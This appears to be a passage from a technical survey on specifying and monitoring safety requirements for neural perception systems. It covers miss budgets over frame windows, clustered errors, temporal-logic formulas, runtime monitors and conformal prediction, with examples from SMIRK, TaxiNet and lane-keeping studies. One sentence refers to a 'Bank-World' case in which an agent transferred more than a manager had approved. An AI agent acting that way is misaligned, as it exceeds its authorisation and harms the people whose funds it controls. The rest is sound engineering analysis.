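Xu and colleagues apply window budgets to systems that include neural networks, but the budgets still concern deadlines. They treat late computations and inaccurate networks as imperfections and ask how far these can together push a vehicle from its ideal path. One of their designs combines a fast, less accurate network on the vehicle with a slower, more accurate one in the cloud.

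They also point out that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can check any budget of this type. If the budget allows one miss in any five frames, the machine only has to store how many more hits are needed before another miss is allowed. That takes five states, plus one for a violation.

Another approach is to bound the probability of failure, as *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) does for robots whose perception sometimes fails to detect something. It uses a conservative bound because failures close together in time may be related.

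### SMIRK's requirement and its results

SMIRK's specification lets at most 1% of five-frame windows contain two or more misses of a pedestrian within 80 metres. The results tables in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, however, use a limit of 3%.

If a detector's misses are independent and occur at the permitted per-frame rate of 7%, they spoil about 4.2% of windows, which exceeds both the 1% and 3% limits. By the same binomial formula, such a detector needs a per-frame miss rate of no more than about 3.3% to meet the 1% limit, and about 5.8% to meet the 3% limit.

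If misses are not independent, the per-frame miss rate only limits the share of bad windows to a wide range. Each miss belongs to at most five windows, and a bad window contains at least two misses, so there can be at most 2.5 bad windows per miss. At a 7% miss rate, the share of bad windows could be anywhere from zero to 17.5%.

The SMIRK team tested the detector on two sets of simulated images, one for internal tests and one for independent verification. In both sets, the simulated car stood still while pedestrians and other objects moved. The team tested the detector alone and with a "safety cage", a second neural network that rejects images unlike the training data. The cage is meant to stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

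| | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad windows, internal tests | 1% in the specification, 3% in the results tables | 216 of 101,564 (0.21%) | 239 of 101,564 (0.24%) |
| Bad windows, verification | 1% in the specification, 3% in the results tables | 201 of 152,395 (0.13%) | 3,499 of 152,090 (2.3%) |
| False positives per image, internal tests | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% |
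| False positives per image, verification | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

With the cage, the verification result is 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports the requirement as satisfied. The detector alone easily meets the 1% limit but produces too many false positives. So on the verification data, neither version meets the specification as written.

The published counts also show that the cage rejected 2,762 correct detections in the verification data, all of them within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 (92%) were of the only adult man in that data, a construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers. An overall percentage of bad windows doesn't show that the rejections were concentrated on one pedestrian, but a separate limit for each type of pedestrian could.

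Despite the broken budget, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 planned simulation scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The results are reassuring for these scenarios, but four runs with the construction worker are too few to show that the rejected detections are harmless.

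### How strongly SMIRK's misses cluster

The same tables provide a test of the assumption that misses are independent. In the internal tests with the cage, the detector missed the pedestrian in 193 of the 101,493 frames that showed one within 80 metres, or 0.19%. If the misses were independent, about 0.0036% of windows, or about four, would contain two or more. In fact 239 windows (0.24%) did, some 65 times the predicted number.

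The published figures do not include the lengths of the streaks. A streak of two or more misses, with enough hits on either side, produces two more bad windows than it has misses, so the 239 bad windows could have come from 23 separate streaks averaging about eight misses each. Other arrangements could give the same total.

In the verification data, SMIRK fails its specification only because its misses cluster. With the cage, the detector missed 2,972 of 152,186 pedestrian frames, or about 2.0%. Independent misses at this rate would spoil about 0.37% of windows, which is within the 1% limit. The actual share was six times higher. A team that measured only the per-frame rate and assumed independence would have wrongly concluded that SMIRK met its specification.

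In the internal tests, the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture in only 778 of 139,526 images, but these images contained 185 of the 212 misses across all distances. Someone who walks into view is likely to touch the edge for several frames in a row, so the misses tend to occur close together.

The safety cage's rejection rule could also create streaks, because once the cage rejects an object, it rejects that object in every later frame. If it wrongly rejects a pedestrian once, the error lasts as long as the pedestrian is in view. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* does not identify this rule as the cause of the bad windows, and the published counts are not enough to determine whether it is.

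Clustering also makes combining several frames, a common remedy for missed detections, less effective. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, consider a detector that is right 90.2% of the time. If the system accepts a pedestrian whom the detector detects in at least two of three frames, and errors are independent between frames, the figure rises to 97.3%. If the detector instead misses the same 9.8% of pedestrians in every frame, the figure stays at 90.2%.

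## Turning a window budget into a per-frame error rate

Developers usually train and test a detector on single images, so someone has to translate a budget for a window of frames into an error rate per frame. Setting the two figures separately can produce a requirement that makes little sense. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative requirement for a module that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The module must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs per second, the rate they specify for its confidence score, the module produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, and an error rate of 1% would mean 1,800 errors. Making only one error would require an accuracy of 99.9994%.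 A module that is right exactly 99% of the time could meet the second limit only if all 1,800 errors came in a row, lasting six minutes, and counted as one false classification.

### A two-state burst model

The translation depends on how errors are linked, and a simple model shows how much. It needs two numbers: the overall miss rate $p$, and the chance $a$ that a miss is followed by another miss. Whether the detector misses the next frame depends only on whether it missed the current one. The chance that a given frame and the $k-1$ frames after it are all misses is then

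$$p\,a^{k-1}$$

If misses are independent, $a$ equals $p$ and the formula becomes $p^k$.

If a detector misses 2% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row starting at a given frame is $0.02^5$, or $3.2 \times 10^{-9}$. If each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance is $0.02 \times 0.8^4$, or about 0.008, which is 2.6 million times higher. At ten frames per second, the detector with independent misses would begin a streak of five or more about once in a year of continuous driving, while the detector with correlated misses would do so 59 times an hour.

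Halving the overall miss rate makes five misses in a row 32 times rarer if misses are independent, but only twice as rare in the burst model if $a$ stays the same. In that model, shortening the streaks helps more. Lowering $a$ from 80% to 40% makes five misses in a row 16 times rarer, even if the overall miss rate doesn't change.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find the acceptable miss rate per frame. If a requirement allows five misses in a row to start at no more than one frame in a million, a developer who assumes independence can accept a miss rate of 6.3%. With $a$ at 80%, the limit is 0.00024%. In one test, SMIRK's misses spoiled 65 times as many windows as expected under independence, which suggests that the choice of statistical model matters in practice.

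Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a two-state model of this kind into a driving simulator. Their simulated car follows another vehicle towards a red light while the perception output randomly loses that vehicle. They set the overall detection rate separately from the average length of the gaps in detection, which went up to ten seconds.

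### Seven misses in twelve images

Pai converts a window budget into a per-image error rate for a system that warns pilots about No Entry signs. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of 12 images, in any order. The pilot therefore gets no warning if the network misses the sign in seven or more images, and the chance of that must stay below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. According to the binomial formula, the chance reaches this limit at a miss rate of about 12.4% per image. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which lowers the chance of no warning to about 0.5 in 10,000.

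In the burst model, the miss rate is the same 10%, but a miss is followed by another 80% of the time. The chance is then about 570 in 10,000, nearly 300 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the network could miss only about one image in 2,600.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive camera images are correlated, so the binomial formula's assumption of independence does not hold. Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it only serves to set the requirement. Random misses lie between perfect detection and consistent failure, and testers must later use correlated images to check every requirement, including the limit on unconfirmed signs. Checking that limit protects the aircraft, because a network could otherwise meet the 10% target and still fail to confirm one sign in 17.

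The 10% target is not necessary for safety either. A network that missed the sign in every second image would have a miss rate of 50%, but it would find the sign in six of any 12 consecutive images, so the system would confirm every sign.

### The York lane-centring study

A much longer window makes the assumed link matter even more. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, start from a safety target for a whole car and work down to targets for one neural network. The network, in a study by researchers at the University of York, finds lane markings for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h). The requirements run as follows:

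1. The car may leave the safe part of the road with a probability of less than $10^{-8}$ per hour.
2. The estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour.
3. When the network finds no markings, the system may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.
4. The network must be right at least 88.9% of the time. It must also have a recall above 0.910 (the share of real markings it finds) and a precision above 0.995 (the share of reported markings that are real).

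Between the third and fourth steps, the study gives two limits. The share of frames in which the network reports no marking, rightly or wrongly, may be at most 0.798, and the share of wrong outputs at most 0.027. Shahbeigi and colleagues do not show the full arithmetic, but readers can reconstruct it.

The 0.798 limit matches what you get by treating errors in different frames as independent. The study turns 0.94 seconds into 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second, and uses a failure limit of $6 \times 10^{-10}$. The 94th root of $6 \times 10^{-10}$ is 0.798. If frames were independent, a network could report nothing in four frames out of five and almost never do so 94 times in a row. But real gaps in lane markings don't fall at random. The car covers 29 metres in 94 frames, so a 29-metre stretch of worn-away paint would be enough to cause 94 misses in a row.

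For wrong outputs, the study describes a failure chance that starts at $p$ and grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame. Multiplying the chances for all 143 frames gives

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} 1.05^{\,i}\,p \;=\; 1.05^{10153}\,p^{143} \;\le\; 6 \times 10^{-10}$$

The solution is $p = 0.027$, as published, and corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973.

The idea behind this formula is reasonable, because one error often makes the next more likely. But the factors are supposed to be probabilities, and they exceed 1 from the 76th frame on, reaching about 27.5 at the last. Capping them at 1 raises the limit on $p$ to about 0.243, nine times the published value. The chance of another error then reaches 1 at around the 30th frame, after which the error never ends, so the 143-frame limit no longer affects the result.

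The table shows the error rate that each assumption would permit if 143 consecutive errors must have a probability below $6 \times 10^{-10}$.

| Assumed link between errors | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent | 86% |
| Chance grows by 5% each frame, as in the study | 2.7% |
| The same, with no chance above 1 | 24% |
| An error is followed by another 80% of the time | No limit needed |
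| An error is followed by another 90% of the time | 0.19% |
| An error is followed by another 95% of the time | 0.00009% |

Between the last two rows, the average error duration doubles from a tenth to a fifth of a second, which lowers the permitted error rate by a factor of about 2,000. A requirement on how quickly errors must end would therefore do more to prevent a 143-frame error than any plausible accuracy target.

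The limit of $6 \times 10^{-10}$ also has a different time unit from the safety target. It applies to one stretch of 143 frames, but the target is per hour, and an hour contains 360,000 frames at which such a stretch could begin. Dividing the limit by 360,000 would lower 0.798 only to 0.70, and 0.027 only to 0.025, because taking a 94th or 143rd root greatly reduces even very large differences. In the burst model, however, the permitted error rate would fall by the full factor of 360,000.

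### Why 0.889 instead of 0.973

An accuracy of 0.889 permits errors in 11.1% of outputs, about four times what the growth formula allows. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against offline validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the system, but they give no calculation that leads to 0.889. Other safeguards could justify a looser target, but only with an estimate of how many long errors they would stop.

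Whether the accuracy target is far too lax or needlessly strict depends on how one repairs the growth formula. For an error rate of 11.1%, the formula as written gives a "probability" of about $10^{78}$. Capping each factor at 1 gives about $10^{-22}$, far below the limit.

It also has no practical effect, because the recall and precision targets already guarantee an accuracy of at least 0.906, though not 0.973. A network that barely meets both targets would reach 0.973 only if markings were present in no more than about 29% of cases, which is unlikely on a highway with clear lanes.

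The study also requires the mean squared error of correct detections to be below "0.66 m", to match the limit on sideways position. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the limit.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that such formulas cannot cover some errors. If a particular input always causes a failure, the failure can be certain to persist, and they require developers to eliminate it rather than budget for it.

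### Why errors cluster

No single value of $a$ suits every detector, because errors cluster for different reasons.

One cause of errors that recur across frames is a persistent feature of the object. Salay and colleagues compare two reasons a system might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. Interference from rain can vary from frame to frame, so they treat those errors as independent. If the cause is the car's reflective surface, the problem recurs in every frame. Their method therefore uses a separate formula for each condition to calculate the error rate for a sequence from the error rate per frame.

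The burst model fits the reflective car badly because it gives every streak the same chance of ending at each frame. Suppose a detector never recognises 2% of pedestrians and always recognises the rest. Its chance of missing a randomly chosen pedestrian 50 times in a row is 2%, but the burst model with $p$ at 2% and $a$ at 80% gives about 4 in 10 million.

Errors also cluster when conditions change slowly. TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates the worst-case chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts on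 the line and pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Worst-case chance of failure in 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the result of pooling all the images into one set of error rates. It overstates the risk of a bright run tenfold and understates the risk of a dark run by almost half, because lighting does not switch between day and dusk from one frame to the next.

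The system's own actions are a third cause. If TaxiNet gets the aircraft's position wrong, the controller steers away from the centre line, and the next images show the taxiway from an unusual place. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, found that TaxiNet estimates position correctly in 84% of images from the centre line and 25% of images from the far left. They suggest this is because training mostly used images from the centre line. A test on recorded images would not reveal the feedback, because the recording does not change when the network makes a mistake.

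### From confusion rates to the safety of the whole system

To include feedback, engineers can analyse the loop of network, controller and aircraft together. Păsăreanu and colleagues do this without modelling the camera or the inside of the network:

1. They sort 11,108 labelled images by the aircraft's true state. There are five positions (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and three headings (straight, left and right).
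2. For each true position and heading, they count how often TaxiNet reports each possible answer. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix, and its rows give the probability of each error.
3. They put these probabilities in place of the camera and network, and connect them to the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves.
4. A program called PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the paths on which the aircraft ends up more than eight metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

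A reader can follow the first steps by hand using the published probabilities. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, it correctly continues straight 61% of the time. It unnecessarily turns right 27% of the time and left 12% of the time.

After the right turn, the aircraft has a 20% chance of moving to the far right at the next step and a 4% chance of exceeding the heading limit. After the left turn, its chance of moving farther out is under 3%, and its chance of exceeding the heading limit is negligible. Position accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the left is more dangerous, because TaxiNet estimates position correctly only 37% of the time there, compared with 66% on the right. The left is safer because the network recognises a left heading 96% of the time and a right heading only 52% of the time, and the controller uses both position and heading estimates.

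Some errors do no harm. The controller gives the same commands for "left" and "far left", so confusing the two never changes what the aircraft does. TaxiNet makes this mistake in 36% of the images taken from the far left.

### What the closed-loop analysis assumes

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent, representative samples and that the mix of conditions stays fixed over time. At each step, the model draws a new error that depends only on the aircraft's current position and heading. This captures feedback but leaves out persistent features and slow changes in light. The separate calculations for bright and dark images partly account for changes in light, as long as someone has identified the relevant conditions and collected images for each.

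The assumption of independent errors is especially doubtful for one safeguard in the study. A check rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong, and the system takes another reading, up to ten times, before giving up. The check rejects 17.9% of images. If readings are independent, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if the check rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next one too.

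The probabilities in a confusion matrix are also only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the risk to the whole system, but the computation did not finish within two hours for more than four steps.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build the uncertainty into the model from the start. They study a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and give each bin a range of detection rates instead of a single figure. They widen each range further because the detection rate also varies with distance within a bin. Narrower bins reduce this variation but contain fewer images, which increases sampling error.

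They tried the method on an artificial detector with known detection rates. It detects the obstacle 18% of the time at 50 metres and 82% at 20 metres. The car started 50 metres away at 20 m/s. For every bin width they tried, the calculated range for the probability of avoiding a collision contained the value they measured in simulation. Without the extra widening, the range contained that value only for very narrow bins.

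The artificial detector detects an obstacle at random in each frame, independently of other frames, with a probability that depends only on distance. A range of detection rates cannot represent an obstacle that the detector misses in every frame.

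## Writing sequence requirements in temporal logic

The phrase "at most one miss in five frames" does not specify whether the windows overlap or what happens if the run ends partway through one. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, avoids this ambiguity because each formula has exactly one meaning. A program can therefore check a formula against a trace.

The simplest version, linear temporal logic (LTL), starts from basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the detector finds the car" or "the agent makes a payment". Engineers combine these statements using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" (written →), and operators that refer to other steps.

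| Operator | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| next A | A is true at the following step |
| always A | A is true at this step and at every later one |
| eventually A | A is true at this step or at some later one |
| A until B | B is true now or at some later step, and A is true at every step before that |
| previous A | A was true at the step before |
| once A | A is true now or was true at some earlier step |
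| A since B | B is true now or was true earlier, and A has been true at every step after that |

Papers often write □ or G for "always" and ◇ or F for "eventually".

The formal operators can be stricter than the English words. In LTL, "no payment until approval" also requires the approval to arrive at some point, so an agent that never receives approval and never pays anyone would break the rule. The formula "always (payment → once approval)" avoids this problem because a run without payments satisfies it.

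### Time limits and margins

LTL can express time only as a number of steps. Metric temporal logic adds a time interval to each operator, so that "eventually" can become "eventually within 0.5 seconds". That interval covers the current frame and the next five at ten frames per second, or the current frame and the next 15 at 30 frames per second.

Signal temporal logic (STL) also handles measured quantities. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "the distance to the obstacle is at least 3 metres", so one can calculate by how much a run meets or breaks a requirement. This number is called the robustness value. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a small robotic car that comes within 1 metre of a wall. Its run has a robustness of 1, because the path would have to shift by a metre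 before the car touched the wall.

The rules for calculating robustness are short:

- For "the distance is at least 3 metres", subtract 3 from the distance.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and" and "always", take the smallest value.
- For "or" and "eventually", take the largest value.

Suppose a car records its distance from an obstacle five times:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
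| Distance (m) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Margin above 3 m | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The requirement "always at least 3 metres" has a robustness of −0.2, the smallest margin, which means the car broke the rule by coming 20 centimetres too close. "Eventually at least 3 metres" has a robustness of 3.0, the largest margin.

Nesting operators makes it possible to allow a brief error. For example, a requirement might be that at least one of any two consecutive samples is 3 metres or more. The larger margins in the four pairs are 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.0 metres. The smallest of these is 0.5, so the car meets the requirement by half a metre, even though sample 3 is too close.

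A robustness value depends only on the decisive moment, so it does not show how many errors occurred. If all five distances had been 2.8 metres, "always at least 3 metres" would still have scored −0.2. The value also depends on units, because when a formula joins a distance and a speed with "and", its value is the smaller of the two numbers, even though one is in metres and the other in metres per second.

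### Translating three requirements

**"A detected car stays detected for the next three frames."** An obvious translation is

$$\text{always}\,(\text{detected} \rightarrow \text{detected in each of the next three frames})$$

However, this formula is far too strict. If the detector finds the car in frame 1, it must also find it in frame 2. But then the rule applies again from frame 2, and so on. The detector may never lose the car, even when the car drives out of view. The rule should apply only to new detections:

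$$\text{always}\,(\text{detected} \wedge \text{not previous detected} \rightarrow \text{detected in each of the next three frames})$$

A formula can easily fail to match its explanation. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) formalises a similar requirement, that each object must exist in the next two frames. Its explanation covers every object in any three consecutive frames, but its formula covers only objects that were absent from the previous frame. A car that appears for three frames, vanishes for one and returns for three satisfies the formula but not the explanation.

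Whoever writes the requirement must also decide how to treat the end of the trace. Under the usual rules for finite traces, "next A" is false at the last step, so a car that first appears in the last frame would break the requirement. A variant called "weak next" is true at the last step.

**"At most one miss in any five frames."** This budget means that four hits must follow every miss:

$$\text{always}\,(\text{miss} \rightarrow \text{hit in each of the next four frames})$$

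The formula is short only because the budget is so small. If the budget allows $m$ misses in $k$ frames, the formula has to rule out every way in which $m$ more misses could follow a miss within the window. There are

$$\binom{k-1}{m}$$

of these. One miss in five frames gives 4 cases, and two in ten give 36. The budget from the stopped-car example, 13 misses in 55 frames, gives about 1.1 trillion.

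A program can shorten the list by reusing parts of the formula. "At most 13 misses in 55 frames" holds if the current frame is a miss and the next 54 contain at most 12, or if it is a hit and the next 54 contain at most 13. Repeating this step produces at most 770 smaller formulas, one for each combination of misses and frames. A computer can handle that many, but a safety engineer couldn't read the result. No LTL formula can express "at most 7% of all frames so far", because a machine with a fixed number of states can check any LTL formula, while checking a share over a run of unlimited length requires a count that can grow without limit.

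Extensions with counting solve the problem directly. They add a term for the number of steps in a window at which a fact is true, so the budget becomes

$$\text{always}\,(\text{misses in the last 55 frames} \le 13)$$

Engineers can get the same result in ordinary STL if a separate program calculates the running count and supplies it as a signal. The robustness value is then the number of misses left in the budget at the worst moment. For a budget of one miss in five, Detector A from the first section scores 0 because it uses exactly its budget. Detector B, with four misses in a row, scores −3.

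Other extensions replace the smallest margin in a window with the average. If a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, the average over five frames is the share of misses, and a limit of 0.2 expresses the budget. Averaging margins is riskier because it can hide a violation. The five distances above have an average margin of 1.36 metres, even though the car came too close.

**"No payment without earlier approval of that payee."** The important word is "that". The formula "always (payment → once approval)" would let an approval for one supplier justify a payment to another. The rule has to link the two events:

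$$\text{for every payee } p:\quad \text{always}\,(\text{pay } p \rightarrow \text{once approve } p)$$

Plain LTL can't quantify over payees, so it needs a separate copy of the rule for each one. Logics with quantifiers can state the rule in a single formula.

Even this version permits any number of payments after one approval. To make each approval valid for only one payment, the condition after the arrow can be "previous (no payment to $p$ since approval of $p$)". The rule also leaves out amounts, so it would not have caught the transfer in *Bank-World*, where the manager had approved a smaller sum. To catch that transfer, a rule must match the amount as well as the payee.

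Language models can write such formulas, but they often change the requirement's meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. That language is not a temporal logic, but the danger is similar because a formula can be grammatically valid and still express the wrong rule. A sensible precaution is to test each formula on a few short traces that should pass and a few that should fail.

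### Logics for perception

STL works well if the system has a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance. But a detector may output two cars in one frame and five in the next, each with a class, a confidence score and a bounding box.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) can refer to "every object in this frame" or "some object in this frame", and can compare an object's properties at different times. Skysong Innovations, which markets the technology, gives a typical requirement: if the detector labels a cyclist with more than 70% confidence, the confidence must not fall below 60% in the next five frames. A checker would proceed as follows:

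1. Go through the objects in the current frame and select each cyclist with a confidence above 70%.
2. Store the cyclist's identification number and the current frame number.
3. In each of the next five frames, look for an object with the same number.
4. Report a violation if the object is missing or its confidence is below 60%.

None of these steps requires a person to label the video. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues use TQTL to compare two neural detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and argue that TQTL gives useful information even without correct labels. *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* uses a TQTL formula to find image sequences in which a standard detector fails to detect pedestrians accurately, and then applies a model specialised for bad weather.

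TQTL cannot express how regions overlap. Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which adds operations on bounding boxes, such as intersection and area. An engineer can use it to require that a car's box overlap its earlier position, since real cars do not jump across the image.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues were motivated partly by a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. They report that several sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing how it classified the pedestrian and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. They therefore formalise the requirement that each new object gets a class within one second and keeps it until the object disappears.

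They tested this rule on six frames (0.2 seconds) from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. SqueezeDet classified one object as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, which broke the rule. Its confidence score for the same object fell from 0.75 to 0.57 between the first two frames, which broke a separate rule about sudden drops in confidence.

The larger finding was that KITTI's human labelers had used the label "largely occluded" inconsistently in 17 of 21 recordings. The team found this by checking the labels against the rule that if an object disappears away from the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. Checking one recording of 390 images took less than two seconds and found three such cases. Inconsistent labels matter because developers use them both to train detectors and to count the detectors' errors.

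The time needed to check a formula depends mainly on how many objects it compares at once. With three object variables, doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by about eight. In one test on 25 frames, the time rose from 0.06 seconds with five objects per frame to 20 seconds with 40. Checking such a formula is practical for analysing recordings but too slow for a moving car.

For simpler patterns, engineers can use regular expressions, the notation programmers use to search text. Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues (2024) extend them in *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* to search for patterns such as a car in at least three consecutive frames. Their program found more than 20,000 matches in 296 milliseconds. But this pattern would match even if each frame showed a different car, so it is suitable for finding interesting scenes but not for checking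 that a detector keeps track of one particular car.

### How a monitor works

A monitor reads the trace one step at a time. It does not need to store the whole trace, because each rule depends on only a small part of the past.

For the budget of one miss in any five frames, the monitor can use a ring buffer, a list of five slots that it reuses in order. The slots start out filled with hits, and the miss count starts at zero. For each new frame, the monitor does the following:

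1. It looks at the slot with the oldest result. If that result is a miss, it subtracts 1 from the count.
2. It overwrites the slot with the new result. If the new result is a miss, it adds 1 to the count.
3. If the count is above 1, it reports that the requirement is broken.
4. It moves to the next slot, returning to the first after the fifth.

For Detector B, the count stays at 0 for eight frames, rises to 1 at the ninth and reaches 2 at the tenth, when the monitor reports the violation. A budget over 55 frames needs 55 slots, but the work per frame does not increase.

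The monitor stores the current value of "once approve $p$" for each payee, because a buffer of recent steps could miss an approval from hours ago. This value is true if someone approves the payee now or if it was already true at the previous step. In practice, the monitor keeps a list of approved payees, adds a name after each approval, and checks the list before each payment. The list grows with the number of payees but not with the length of the run.

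Rules about the future take longer to check. To check that a new car stays detected for three frames, the monitor has to wait for up to three more frames. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that checks such rules when they are written in perception logics. The program calculates from the formula how many past and future frames it needs, and keeps that many in a buffer.

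PerceMon, connected to a driving simulator, monitored rules including one for consistent detection. Under this rule, if the detector reports an object with more than 80% confidence and the object is well inside the image, it must have been present in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence. With an average of ten objects, checking each new frame took about half a millisecond, far less than the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames per second.

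Because this rule checks earlier frames, it catches a pedestrian who vanishes for a frame and then returns, but not one whom the detector loses for good. It also gives a false alarm when someone steps out from behind a parked van in the middle of the image. A rule that checks later frames would catch the permanent loss, with a delay of one frame.

At each step, a monitor gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the requirement, "violated" if every continuation would violate it, and "undecided" otherwise.

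| Requirement | When the monitor can report "holds" | When it can report "broken" |
|---|---|---|
| At most one miss in any five frames | At the end of the run | At the second miss within five frames |
| No payment without earlier approval of that payee | At the end of the run | At the first unapproved payment |
| The detector finds the pedestrian within half a second | When it finds the pedestrian | When half a second has passed |
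| The agent eventually sends the report | When it sends the report | At the end of the run |

The verdict on the first two requirements, which are typical safety rules, is always "undecided" during a good run. An operator who wants earlier information needs a prediction.

### Predicting whether a run will break its rule

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) predicts the outcome of an unfinished run with a stated confidence. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictor's errors on past cases to put a margin around its next prediction. It works with any predictor, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

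Suppose a car has to stay at least 3 metres from obstacles for the next ten seconds, and engineers want 95% confidence. The more direct of the two methods that Lindemann and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. The engineers collect complete runs. They use some to train a program that predicts the rest of a run from its beginning, and set aside $k$ others for calibration.
2. For each calibration run, they stop at the same point, predict the rest and calculate the robustness value of the predicted run. They then subtract the robustness value of the real run. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
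3. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $p$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of being wrong:

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

4. During a new run, the monitor predicts the robustness value and subtracts the chosen error. The real value will be at least this high with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

With 99 calibration runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the engineers take the 95th smallest error, say 0.6 metres. If the predicted margin in a new run is 1.0 metre, the lower bound is 0.4 metres, and the monitor can report with 95% confidence that the car will keep its distance. If the predicted margin is 0.5 metres, the lower bound is −0.1 metres, and the monitor cannot report this with 95% confidence, although the car may still be unlikely to break the rule. To predict a violation with confidence, engineers can apply the method to the opposite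 requirement.

This works because, if the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest.

The method does not require errors to be independent from frame to frame, a major advantage over the binomial formula. Misses can cluster within a run, because each complete run counts as one observation. But it does have other requirements:

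- **Independent runs from one source.** The new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. If the engineers collected those in summer, the guarantee does not cover snow. It may also fail if the monitor's warnings change how the car drives.
- **A time limit.** Every operator in the formula must cover a finite period. "Always", without an end, is not allowed.
- **Enough runs.** For 95% confidence, engineers need at least 19 calibration runs. To limit the chance of error to 1 in 10,000, they need at least 9,999. With fewer, the margin is infinite and the prediction useless.

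The confidence is also an average over all runs. If 90% of runs are in daylight and 10% at dusk, a monitor could be right 99% of the time in daylight and only 59% at dusk, and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee applies to a prediction at one chosen moment, so a monitor that makes a prediction at every frame has many chances to be wrong in a single run.

### Wrong facts and missing probabilities

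A formula's usefulness is limited by the accuracy of the detector that supplies its basic facts. For example, if a car's detector never finds a pedestrian, the car satisfies the rule "always (pedestrian detected → brake)" even if it hits them. Consistency rules have the same weakness, because a detector that misses someone in every frame is still consistent.

Tracking errors can also cause errors in a monitor's output. In the six KITTI frames, a pedestrian on the right is number 4 in the first frame and number 3 in the second, although the box has hardly moved. The pedestrian who disappeared from the detector's output was the original number 3, near the middle of the image. A rule that identifies objects by these numbers is correct that an object is missing but picks out the wrong one.

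Comparing several components can reduce the dependence on a single detector. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) object in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* that monitors based on TQTL check only one component. They propose cross-checking, for example by comparing a car's position from satellite navigation with its position from a laser scanner. They also show that a system needs at least $2t+1$ components in total to be sure of identifying $t$ faulty ones, since faulty components can agree with one another.

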